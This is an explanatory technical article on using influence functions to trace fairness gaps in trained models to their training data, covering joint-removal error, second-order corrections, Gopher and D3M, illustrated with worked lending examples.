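The difficulty is the size of the Hessian, since GloVe fits many parameters for each of thousands of words. Brunet and colleagues treat all the parameters except the word vectors as constants. The Hessian then separates into one small block per word, and removing a document affects only the words whose counts it changes. They estimate new vectors for the words in the test and recalculate the bias from them, so they approximate the change in the embedding but not the metric.

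*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) predicts the effect of removing sets of documents from the training data while holding the other parameters constant. On Simple English Wikipedia and on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, its predictions agreed closely with the results of removing the documents and training again. This is good support for the approximation in GloVe, but not in other models.

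### Changing labels, groups and features

A bank may want to correct a file instead of removing it. If the correction turns $z$ into $\tilde z$, the estimated change in the gap is

$$\mathcal{I}_F(z)-\mathcal{I}_F(\tilde z),$$

the effect of taking out the old version and putting in the new one. In logistic regression, the training gradient is $(p-y)x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the label. With $c=\frac1n\nabla F^{\top}H^{-1}x$, removing the file changes the gap by about $(p-y)c$, and flipping its label changes it by about $(1-2y)c$. For a recorded defaulter whom the model gives a 10% chance of repaying, a flip therefore has ten times the effect of removal.

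Adebayo and colleagues tested whether influence could find wrong labels. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random, ranked the examples by their influence on calibration error within each group (the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy), and calculated the share of the top 50 that had flipped labels. They did not compare calibration error between groups. An appendix table appears to report this share as 0.69 to 0.82 when ranking by the influence of the label, 0.45 to 0.51 by the influence of the whole example, and 0.11 to 0.21 by training loss. Picking examples at random would give 0.10 to 0.30.

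Their formula for label influence uses the derivative with respect to the label, which for logistic regression is $-x$ whether the label is right or wrong. A ranking can detect errors only if it also accounts for the direction of the correction, as the factor $1-2y$ does above.

They also relabeled the top 20% of examples and briefly trained the model further, which improved calibration in every group, most in the smallest. According to an accompanying theorem, such relabeling cannot increase a group's calibration error. However, the proof only shows that an upper bound on the error falls, and the error could still rise while staying under the new bound.

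Errors in the test labels are a separate problem because they distort the target function. In one study, flipping 10% of the test labels on an income task changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. Across the study's experiments, the smallest group's calibration error changed about 1.5 times as much as the largest group's.

Yao and Liu extend the approach to changes in a person's group or features. Changing only the protected attribute has no effect if the model doesn't receive it, so they train a generator that converts the features of a person in one group into plausible features for the other, close to the original ones. The existing model then labels the new example, so the label can reflect the same bias that the bank is trying to explain.

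In one study, researchers replaced high-influence examples with altered versions and retrained the model, using synthetic data, COMPAS, Adult and a set of celebrity photographs. Gaps generally narrowed. Changing labels worked well on the real datasets but less well on the synthetic one, where all the labels were correct. After the researchers changed the 10% of labels with the most influence in the synthetic data, the demographic parity difference was 12.4%. When 5% to 25% of the labels were noisy, the same procedure left a difference of between 0.05% and 6.5%. Because every label the method picked out in the clean data was correct, a label's large influence on the gap is a reason to check it but not evidence of an error.

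On COMPAS, too, label changes had the largest influences. Based on the algebra, this is probably because the model usually fits a flipped label badly, which makes the gradient large, while a generated example has the label the model already predicts.

To test their estimates, Yao and Liu removed COMPAS examples in batches of 100, ordered by influence, and retrained the model after each removal. The actual changes were roughly proportional to the predicted ones. But Yao and Liu measured both with the log-odds surrogate, so the test supports their estimates of how the model changes but doesn't show that its decisions changed accordingly.

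### Editing a model without retraining

Sattigeri and colleagues use the estimated change in the parameters to edit a trained model directly. To drop a set of examples $T$, they move the parameters to

$$\hat\theta+\frac1n\sum_{z\in T}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

One method ranks the training examples by their influence on a surrogate for the gap in validation data, then adds them to a set $T$ in that order until the actual validation gap stops narrowing. The edited model can make decisions without data on group membership.

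Dropping 500 examples in this way reduced the demographic parity difference on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.01 on public health insurance data, and from 0.17 to 0.03 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The researchers also edited toxicity classifiers built on BERT, a language model whose own parameters they kept fixed. They compared comments associated with Muslims with all other comments:

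| Part trained on top of BERT | Gap before | Gap after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.246 | 0.011 | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 0.261 | 0.008 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| 4 added input tokens | 0.268 | 0.042 | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| 10 added input tokens | 0.234 | 0.089 | 58.3% | 56.6% |

Training with a penalty on the gap reduced it to 0.185 with the linear classifier and 0.054 with the nonlinear one. The edits did better, but these classifiers had little accuracy to lose, since they were not very good to begin with and guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

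The results are stronger evidence that the edit works than that the dropped examples caused the gap. The researchers' approximation of the Hessian is correct only up to a scaling factor, and they chose that factor to minimize the validation gap. The edit may therefore have moved the parameters further than retraining without those examples would have. Adding up hundreds of individual influences also introduces errors. A bank that wants to check whether particular files caused a gap should remove them and retrain the model.

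### Choosing and reweighting training data

More recent methods use influence to decide what to train on. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, choose new examples to label and add to the training data. They leave out the Hessian and estimate how a single training step on a new example $z'$ would change a smooth fairness loss $\Phi$ on validation data:

$$-\eta\,\nabla\Phi(\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta),$$

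where $\eta$ is the size of the step. They select examples that should reduce both this loss and the ordinary prediction loss. Only the validation data need group labels. On the celebrity photographs, this gave much smaller gaps than competing selection methods at similar accuracy. On Adult it had the smallest equal opportunity gap but was only comparable on demographic parity.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (December 2025) reweight existing data in *IFFair*. For each training example, they estimate how removing it would change the total loss in each group. If removal would lower the disadvantaged group's total loss relative to the other group's, the example becomes a candidate for a lower weight. They then use optimization to search for the smallest weight reductions that achieve a chosen share of the possible improvement, within a limit on the drop in accuracy, and retrain the model with the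 new weights.

Comparing groups by total loss instead of average loss can mislead when the groups differ in size. Suppose A has 900 people and B has 100, and removing an example would raise each person's loss by 0.001. Total loss would rise by 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so the example would become a candidate for a lower weight, even though it helps everyone equally and has no effect on the gap in average loss.

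In tests with logistic regression, the method still narrowed the gap by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and metric, and never widened it. The following table shows demographic parity differences and accuracy for a small neural network. "Simple reweighting" gives more weight to rare combinations of group and label.

| Dataset | Gap, original | Gap, IFFair | Gap, simple reweighting | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, IFFair | Accuracy, simple reweighting |
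|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.202 | 84.2% | 84.1% | 80.3% |
| COMPAS | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| German Credit | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.253 | 76.0% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| MEPS (medical care) | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 78.5% |

The improvement on Adult is small. On COMPAS, simple reweighting narrowed the gap more, but at a higher cost in accuracy.

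### Neural networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is usually false for neural networks. Retraining may take a network to a different minimum, partly because training is random, but the formula describes only small parameter changes around the current one.

Even for small movements, the estimate can be unreliable because the formula divides by the curvature in each direction. A nearly flat direction therefore gives a very large estimate. A curvature of 0.001 gives a multiplier of 1,000, and a curvature of −0.001 gives −1,000, which reverses the predicted movement. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature. A constant of 0.01 changes these multipliers to about 91 and 111.

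Damping stabilizes the estimates by changing what they estimate, which becomes the effect of retraining with an extra penalty for moving away from the current parameters. This can reverse the sign of an example's estimated influence. Suppose an example's influence on the gap is the sum of 0.0002/0.01 from a flat direction and −0.01/1 from a steep one, or +0.01 in total. Adding a damping constant of 0.1 to each denominator changes the sum to 0.0002/0.11 − 0.01/1.1, or about −0.007.

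Large networks also have too many parameters for anyone to compute the whole Hessian. Yao and Liu approximate the product of its inverse with a vector by repeating a simple update. Sattigeri and colleagues warn that such methods can be inaccurate and become unstable if the curvatures fall outside the range from 0 to 1. They approximate the Hessian from the training gradients instead:

$$\hat H=\lambda I+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)^{\top}.$$

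This matrix has no negative curvature, and $\lambda$ acts as damping. Pang and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the Hessian, but they then estimate the effect of the next training step rather than of full retraining.

Many researchers also calculate influence for only part of the network or for a simpler model. Adebayo and colleagues studied label errors in neural networks and boosted trees but calculated influence only for logistic regression. Yang and colleagues used only the last layer of their network, and Pang and colleagues used the last two layers of their image model. Using only the last layers leaves out any effect an example had on the earlier ones, such as helping them recognize a proxy for the protected attribute. The BERT experiments don't have this problem, because training on the toxicity data didn't change BERT's own parameters.

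Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* that someone can deliberately alter a model's influence attributions by making small changes to the model, even for logistic regression, where the influence formula is best justified.

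## The joint influence of many training examples

A bank that suspects one branch's loan files of widening the approval gap needs to know what would happen without all of those files at once. This is the leave-group-out effect, the actual change in the target function $F$ after retraining without a set of examples $T$:

$$F(\hat\theta_{-T})-F(\hat\theta).$$

Retraining for every set of interest takes too long, so the usual estimate adds up the influences of the individual examples:

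$$\sum_{z\in T}\mathcal{I}_F(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{z\in T}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The estimate is a sum because it is linear. It takes the rate at which $F$ starts to change when the examples in $T$ lose a tiny amount of weight, and extrapolates that rate until they have no weight left. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity is a property of this approximation, not of retraining.

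The summed influences of individual examples can differ from the actual effect of removing them together. Suppose the data are eight zeros and two ones, and the model is their mean, 0.2, which is also the target function. With half the squared distance as the loss, the gradient at a one is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The estimated effect of removing either one is therefore −0.8/10 = −0.08, and the sum for both is −0.16. Removing both ones actually changes the mean by −0.20, because only zeros remain.

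Better estimates for the individual examples would not solve the problem. Removing a single one lowers the mean to 1/9, a change of −0.089, and doubling that gives only −0.178. The second removal has a larger effect than the first because fewer numbers remain.

In general, let $n$ numbers have mean $m$, and remove $k$ of them with mean $m_T$. The true change is

$$\frac{nm-km_T}{n-k}-m=\frac{k(m-m_T)}{n-k},$$

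while the sum of influences is $k(m-m_T)/n$. The true effect is $n/(n-k)$ times the estimate. That ratio is 1.25 for the two ones, about 1.05 when 5% of the data go, and 2 when half do.

### The examples that remain

In a model with several parameters, the ratio depends on how many of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. In the earlier lending model, an applicant's score is the share of past borrowers with the same kind of credit history who repaid. Suppose the training data contain 50 borrowers with a long history, 40 of whom repaid. If the bank removes 30 of those who repaid, the score for a long history falls from 40/50 to 10/20, a change of −0.30. The influence of each removed file on the score is −0.2/50 = −0.004, so the sum is only −0.12. The ratio is 50/20 = 2.5, and would stay 2.5 even if the bank had a million files on people with short histories. The sum is therefore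 likely to be least accurate for data about small groups and unusual applicants.

The error arises because the influence formula uses the curvature of the loss over all the data, including the examples that the bank is removing. A single Newton step corrects this by using only the curvature that remains:

$$\hat\theta_{-T}\approx\hat\theta+\Bigl(H-\frac1n\sum_{z\in T}\nabla^2_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\Bigr)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_{z\in T}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

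In both examples this gives the exact answer, because the curvature of a squared error doesn't depend on the parameters. However, it requires a new matrix inverse for every set, and the result is no longer a sum over examples.

For $k$ copies of one example, the Newton estimate of a change in a linear prediction is the sum of influences multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-kh},$$

where $h$ is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies. The leverage is 1/10 for one of the ten numbers and 1/50 for a borrower with a long history, which gives the ratios 1.25 and 2.5 again. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) derive this result for models such as logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Regularization limits the ratio, because it supplies curvature that stays when the examples go.

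### Accurate rankings and inaccurate sizes

The same paper contains the main experimental test of the sum. Koh and colleagues used logistic regression on six datasets. On five of them, they built sets of 0.25% to 25% of the training data to try to make the approximation fail. In some sets, the examples shared a feature value or came from one cluster. In others, they all had a large influence on the same test case, in the same direction. The researchers retrained the model without each set and recorded the change in a test prediction, in the loss on a test case, and in the loss on the removed examples.

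The predicted changes were often badly wrong in size but ranked the sets well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. The sum usually had the right sign but was too small, except for sets whose removal should have lowered the test loss. The largest sets were 100 times the size of the smallest, so some of the correlation is probably due to removing more data tending to have a larger effect.

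Two of the datasets also had natural groups. In one, software had turned people's written explanations into 28 rules, which labeled sentences according to whether a chemical causes a disease. The sum ranked the rules almost perfectly by their effect on test loss. Each rule could assign only positive labels or only negative ones, so removing a rule that covered many sentences helped the model on one class and hurt it on the other. Koh and colleagues note that adding the effects on the two classes would have hidden this. The sixth dataset, with 392,702 pairs of sentences, was too large for thousands of retrainings, so the researchers studied only the groups of examples written by each crowdworker. The rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. When a worker's examples helped the model with some genres of text, they tended to hurt it with others.

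### Why the pattern can fail

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues split the error of the sum into the difference between retraining and the Newton step and the difference between the Newton step and the sum. The first part was small on most of their data, so they focused on the second. They proved that, apart from the error of the Newton step and some higher-order terms, the sum underestimates how much removing the examples changes the loss on those same examples. For a test prediction, they could prove this only when the set consists of copies of one example.

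They also built two counterexamples. In one, each removed set consists of copies of a single point, so the sum of influences always underestimates the effect of removing the set. The factor $1/(1-kh)$ is large for some sets and close to 1 for others, so the sums rank the sets incorrectly. In the other, the data have 120 points in 60 dimensions. They picked pairs of points for which the Newton step moves the parameters in a very different direction from the sum of influences, and a test case for which the two estimates were uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. These cases are artificial, but the theory allows similar failures on real data when regularization is weak. It is still not fully clear why the rankings were so good in practice.

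Later theory gives a better idea of when the Newton step is worth computing. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyze logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features. For a random set of $k$ examples, the error of the Newton step is of order $kd/n^2$. The distance between the Newton step and the sum is larger by a factor of about

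$$\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The Newton step therefore has the greatest advantage when the number of removed examples is much smaller or much larger than the number of features. For the worst possible sets the advantage can disappear when $k$ is much larger than $d$, because both quantities are then of order $k^2/n^2$. The proof also assumes that $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 loan files, that means removing far fewer than 100, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar behavior for larger random sets.

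### Correcting the change in the parameters

The correction that takes the least computation, from *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divides each example's influence by $1-h$ before summing. In logistic regression, this requires no further matrix inverse. On five image, text and audio datasets, the rescaled sums closely matched the effects of retraining without 0.1% to 5% of the data, while ordinary sums were usually too small. These datasets had between about 0.2 and slightly more than one feature per training example, so a single example could have high leverage. With many more examples than features, the two sums were nearly the same.

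Rescaling accounts for the curvature that each example removes individually, but not for what the examples remove together. For the two ones, it gives −0.178, the sum of the exact individual effects. For the 30 borrowers, it changes the estimate only from −0.120 to −0.122, although the true effect is −0.30. Because of this weakness, the paper's error bound grows with the square of the set's size and with the overlap between examples.

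Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct for the set as a whole. They expand the parameter change to second order in the weight that the examples lose. With $p=k/n$ for the share of the data removed, and $H_T$ for the average Hessian over the removed examples, their estimate for removal is

$$\Delta+\frac{p}{1-p}\bigl(H^{-1}H_T-I\bigr)\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\frac1n\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in T}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

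The factor $1/(1-p)$ is the ratio $n/(n-k)$ from the ten-number example, and it alone turns −0.16 into −0.20. The other term is zero there because every number contributes the same curvature, but it matters when the removed examples are concentrated in one part of the data. For the 30 borrowers, in a dataset that also has 1,000 people with short histories, the full estimate is −0.196. That is closer to −0.30 than the sum is, but a second-order expansion can't capture the whole effect of removing most of the relevant data.

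In tests with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order estimates correlated better with retraining than the ordinary sums. The improvement was usually above 40% when the researchers removed more than 36% of the data at random. For sets drawn from a single class, it was at least 15%, even when the sets were small. With a small neural network, both methods underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with retraining. The tests measured only effects on test-case losses, but Pradhan and colleagues use second-order influence in Gopher, a tool that searches for the training subset behind a disparity.

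### Correcting the change in the target

Heo and colleagues leave the parameter estimate as it is and expand the target function instead. Let $u_z=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ be the parameter shift from example $z$, let $u_T$ be the sum of these shifts over the set, and let $H_F$ be the Hessian of the target function. Their estimate is

$$\frac1n\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top}u_T+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_T^{\top}H_F\,u_T.$$

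The first term is the ordinary sum. The second is a sum over pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself, of

$$\kappa(a,b)=u_a^{\top}H_F\,u_b.$$

This term is useful when the target is a loss. Suppose the target for the ten numbers is half the squared error on a test value of 0, instead of the mean. Removing the ones reduces this loss from 0.02 to 0. The ordinary sum gives a change of 0.2 × (−0.16) = −0.032, which is impossible because the loss would become negative. The second term adds ½ × 0.16² = 0.0128, giving −0.0192, close to the true change of −0.02. The curvature of the loss also helps explain why the sum did not consistently underestimate reductions in test loss in the earlier experiments.

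For logistic regression, $\kappa$ has a simple form. With $p_a$ for the predicted probability, $y_a$ for the label and $x_a$ for the features,

$$\kappa(a,b)=(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\;x_a^{\top}H^{-1}H_F\,H^{-1}x_b.$$

Two examples have similar features when the last factor is positive. If the target is a loss, the sign of $\kappa$ for such a pair depends on the labels. Examples with the same label have a positive $\kappa$ and are redundant. Adding both to the training data lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, and removing both raises it by more, because neither remains to replace the other. Examples with different labels have a negative $\kappa$ and are complementary, because together they help the model locate the boundary between the classes.

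Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression on one image dataset, small neural networks on two image and two regression datasets, and a larger network on photographs. For each combination they chose 50 sets of similar examples, usually 400 per set, and measured the change in average test loss. All the sets for each combination were the same size, so differences in size could not produce a correlation. The ordinary sum did well in some cases, but its rank correlation was near zero in the harder ones. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations and raised it by as much as 0.67. The parameter correction from Basu and colleagues was unstable, and combining it with the interaction term either changed the results little or made them much worse.

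### Scoring groups instead of individuals

Sometimes a bank needs only one score for each branch, data supplier or year. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method for this, which computes one gradient for each group of examples instead of one for each example. With the ordinary Hessian, the result is exactly the sum of the individual influences. The method is no better at capturing interactions, and it gives no detail about what happens inside a group. A branch could score near zero because half its files widen the gap and the other half narrow it.

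If there are no natural groups, the choice of groups matters. Ley and colleagues found that random groups of 64 mixed roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful examples. Clustering examples by their gradients worked best. The researchers then tested how well scores could find training examples with wrong labels. This table shows some of their results, where 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve:

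| Data and method | Individual scores | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit data, TracIn | 0.580 in 10.6 s | 0.566 in 0.28 s |
| Credit data, Fisher influence | 0.604 in 9.25 s | 0.510 in 0.23 s |
| Photographs, TracIn | 0.700 in 558 s | 0.707 in 24.1 s |
| Photographs, influence with LiSSA | 0.656 in 835 s | 0.685 in 447 s |

TracIn multiplies gradients at several points during training and uses no Hessian, so grouping makes it much faster with little loss of accuracy. Fisher influence approximates the Hessian from gradients. Group gradients make that approximation cruder, which may be why the method's scores become almost useless on the credit data. LiSSA gains less speed because it spends much of its time applying the inverse Hessian iteratively.

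The framework allows any function of the trained model as a target, including a fairness metric, but the main experiments measure accuracy and the detection of wrong labels.

### Estimates for a gap between groups

A change in the gap between two groups' rates is harder to predict than a change in either rate. Even if the sum of the examples' individual influences underestimates the change in each rate, it can overestimate the change in the gap or get its sign wrong.

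In the credit history model, for example, the gap in mean scores is 0.3 times the difference between the scores for long and short histories. If half of the 1,000 past borrowers with a short history repaid, the gap is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09. The table shows how the gap changes when the bank removes different sets of files.

| Files removed | Sum of influences | Second-order parameter estimate | Actual change |
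|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with a long history who repaid | −0.036 | −0.059 | −0.090 |
| 300 with a short history who defaulted | −0.045 | −0.064 | −0.064 |
| 30 with a long history and 300 with a short one, all of whom repaid | +0.009 | −0.010 | −0.026 |

According to the sum, removing the 300 defaulters would narrow the gap the most, but removing the 30 borrowers with a long history closes it completely. In the last row, both scores fall, but the sum underestimates the fall for long histories by more, so it wrongly indicates that the gap would widen. The second-order parameter estimate corrects the sign but not the ranking. Heo and colleagues' interaction term makes no difference here, because the gap is a linear function of the two scores and $H_F$ is zero.

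With logistic regression, a gap in mean probability does have curvature. Its interaction term is A's minus B's and can be positive or negative, so "redundant" and "complementary" no longer have their simple meanings.

The table is a hard case because one set contains most of the data on a rare kind of borrower. If no branch supplies a large share of the files on any kind of applicant, the sum is more likely to rank the branches correctly, even when the predicted changes are too small. A bank with 20 branches could use the sum to choose the five that seem to affect the gap most, then retrain without each one in turn to measure the actual change.

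Most of the evidence for such rankings concerns predictions and losses, not disparities. Among the experiments by Koh and colleagues, those with labeling rules come closest to testing disparities, but they are an easy case because each rule helped one class and hurt the other. When two effects have opposite signs, their difference keeps the right sign even if the method underestimates the size of both. The change in the gap is harder to estimate when data raise approvals in both groups or lower them in both, because it is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

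A few studies have used a measure of bias as the target. Brunet and colleagues compared their predictions with the bias of word embeddings retrained without sets of documents. This directly tested the effect of removing a set, but it did not test a linear estimate of the metric, because they did not use one. Yao and Liu removed batches of examples from COMPAS, and the results supported their predicted changes in a disparity, but only for the log-odds surrogate.

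*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) describes an experiment on Adult and two other datasets. The researchers selected every training example with a positive influence on a fairness metric and removed them all with an approximate update to the parameters. Such a set can contain a large part of the data, and individual influences are least reliable as a guide to the joint effect when the set is that large. The researchers also tuned the settings of the influence calculation by hand for each dataset, so a bank could not assume that the same settings would work on its own files.

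## Finding the training subset behind a disparity

A bank that suspects one branch's files can test this by retraining the model without them. If it doesn't suspect any particular files, it can't try every possible subset. Even 400 files contain more than a billion sets of four, and testing them all at one second per retraining would take over 33 years.

The bank also has to decide what kind of subset to look for. Gopher searches for a type of record that can be described in a few words and whose removal eliminates much of the gap. D3M searches for the individual examples that most harm the model's performance on the groups it serves worst. A third approach searches for the smallest set whose removal would reverse a conclusion, such as which group fares better.

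### Gopher and causal responsibility

Pradhan and colleagues, who built Gopher, define the causal responsibility of a set $T$ as the share of the disparity that disappears after retraining without it:

$$R(T)=\frac{F(\hat\theta)-F(\hat\theta_{-T})}{F(\hat\theta)}.$$

If removing some files narrows the approval gap from 0.30 to 0.21, those files have a responsibility of 0.3. Responsibility is negative if the gap widens and above 1 if it reverses. Pradhan and colleagues call the removed set $T$ a root cause only if the gap shrinks without reversing.

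A list of 5,000 file numbers would explain little to the bank, so Gopher searches only subsets that a few conditions can describe, such as "female and under 45". It ranks them by responsibility divided by the share of the data they cover, which favors small subsets with large effects.

The search starts with single conditions and combines them step by step, merging two patterns that differ in only one condition. It drops any pattern that covers too little of the data, usually less than 5%. Adding conditions can only shrink a subset, so this also rules out every pattern that would have been built from it. The search also drops a merged pattern unless its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both patterns it came from. This keeps descriptions short, but the search can miss a subset that needs three conditions if no pair of them passes this test. Finally, it goes down the ranking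 and skips patterns that overlap too much with those already chosen. On the German Credit data, there were 29 candidates with one condition and almost 63,000 with up to six. The search with up to six conditions took about 25 minutes.

Retraining for every candidate subset would take too long, so Gopher estimates responsibility using Basu and colleagues' second-order influence method. In tests on German Credit, these estimates were closer to the results of retraining than ordinary sums of influences were, especially when removing a subset changed the model's parameters only slightly. For small subsets, computing influence estimates was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining.

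The German Credit model favored people aged 45 or over. Women in that age group made up 5% of the training data, and retraining without them removed 55.2% of the gap. Retraining without men in that age group who had duly repaid all their credit (6.25% of the data) removed 35.8%. Most people in these subsets were labeled as good credit risks, so removing them weakened the association between age and good credit in the training data.

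On Adult, one of the subsets Gopher flagged was married men who worked less than 40 hours a week for the federal government. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the dataset reporting household income and including more married men than married women. Their explanation comes from earlier studies of the dataset, since Gopher's search can only identify the subset.

Gopher did worse with a neural network on Adult. The second-order estimates were far too low, and the top three subsets removed only 12%, 11% and 6% of the gap. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, would have eliminated almost the whole gap. Pradhan and colleagues say this pattern didn't make the list because it covers too many people. But by their own formula it would score about 2, higher than the listed patterns, which score 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8. A more likely reason is that the search ranks patterns by estimated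 responsibility, and the estimates were poor.

### Changing records instead of deleting them

Gopher can also search for a change to a subset's features that would narrow the gap. It applies the same change to every record in the subset and estimates the effect from a single training step. It adjusts the change until the estimated gap is as small as possible, keeping every value within its permitted range.

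For the older women in German Credit, the best change was to record them as men under 45, which removed 42.0% of the gap, while deleting them removed 55.2%. On Adult, recording divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over as married removed 13.8% of the gap, slightly more than deleting them.

These changes show which features connect the subset to the gap. They are not meant to correct the women's records. A bank that found a similar result for one branch would know which columns to check against the original paperwork.

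### Responsibilities that add up to more than one

The top three subsets on German Credit have responsibilities of 55.2%, 35.8% and 14.8%, which add up to 105.8%. The total can exceed 100% even when subsets don't overlap. Overlap between the third subset and the first two could account for some of the excess here, but the first two can't overlap each other, because one contains only women and the other only men.

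The credit history model shows why. It gives a score of 0.8 for a long history and 0.5 for a short one, and its gap is 0.09. Removing 30 of the 40 long-history borrowers who repaid closes the gap by lowering the long-history score to 0.5. Removing 375 of the 500 short-history borrowers who defaulted also closes it, by raising the short-history score to 0.8. The two removed sets have no files in common, and each has a responsibility of 1.

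Removing both sets would reverse the gap to −0.09, a joint responsibility of 2. So even if some files are responsible for 55% of the gap, other files can be responsible for more than 45%.

### D3M and the worst-served groups

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, look for individual training examples that lower worst-group accuracy. They start from a datamodel, a simple function that predicts how a trained model will treat an example $z$ from a list of the data used to train it. Theirs is linear. If $D$ is the training set, the prediction is

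$$\sum_{i\in D}\tau_i(z).$$

It predicts the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ is the contribution of including training example $i$, so a negative coefficient means that the example is harmful. The influences used so far have the opposite sign because they give the effect of removing an example.

To estimate the coefficients, they use a method called TRAK. It trains a network, takes the gradient of the log-odds for each example, and compresses these gradients from millions of numbers to a manageable length by multiplying them by a random matrix. With $g(z)$ for the compressed gradient and $p_i$ for the probability that the network gives to training example $i$'s own label, the coefficient is

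$$\tau_i(z)=g(z)^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_j g(z_j)\,g(z_j)^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}g(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

(The paper has the probability for $z$ in the last factor, apparently a misprint.) The formula has the structure of an influence function, with the Hessian approximated from gradients. Because training is random, TRAK averages the coefficients over many networks, typically 100, each trained on half the data.

D3M then needs a validation set with group labels. For each group $g$, it averages the coefficients over the group's validation examples to get $\tau_i(g)$ and measures the original model's average loss $\ell_g$. The alignment score of training example $i$ is a weighted average in which groups with higher losses count for more:

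$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}},\qquad \beta=1.$$

D3M removes every training example with a negative score and retrains the model. For example, if two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. An example that contributes +0.010 to the first group and −0.006 to the second has a score of about −0.002, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, its score would be +0.002 and D3M would keep it.

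Jain and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which a feature that should be irrelevant goes along with the label in the training data. Two use photographs of celebrities and ask whether the person is young, or blond, with gender as the irrelevant feature. Waterbirds asks for the type of bird, which tends to match the background. MultiNLI asks how one sentence relates to another, and negation words give a misleading clue. The groups are combinations of label and feature, such as old women. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

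| Method | Group labels needed | Young or old | Blond or not | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

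DFR retrains only the last layer, on balanced validation data. Group DRO is the worst-group training method that Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. D3M improves greatly on ordinary training in all four tasks, but another method in the table does at least as well on each. Waterbirds suits DFR particularly well because its smallest group has 133 validation examples but only 56 training examples.

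Later papers report higher numbers, but these are only loosely comparable. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists Group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds, above D3M's 87.2% and far above the 72.5% in Jain and colleagues' table. On MultiNLI, *UNMASK* (2026) reports 77.0% with one language model and 73.9% with another, but ordinary training of those two models gave 71.3% and 62.1%. The setup can matter more than the method. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the setting. D3M's rank in such tables is therefore less informative than its gain over ordinary training in the same experiment. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a related method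 that changes the weights of training examples instead of deleting them.

### What D3M removes

The age task gives better evidence that D3M finds the examples that matter. Its training data have 40,000 examples from the overrepresented groups, young women and old men, and 10,000 from the others. Balancing the groups by deletion discards 30,000 examples at random. D3M achieved a higher worst-group accuracy by removing about 10,000. Elsewhere, Jain and colleagues report that balancing removes 2.4 times as many examples as D3M, rather than 3 times. Deleting every example with a negative score removed slightly more than the best number.

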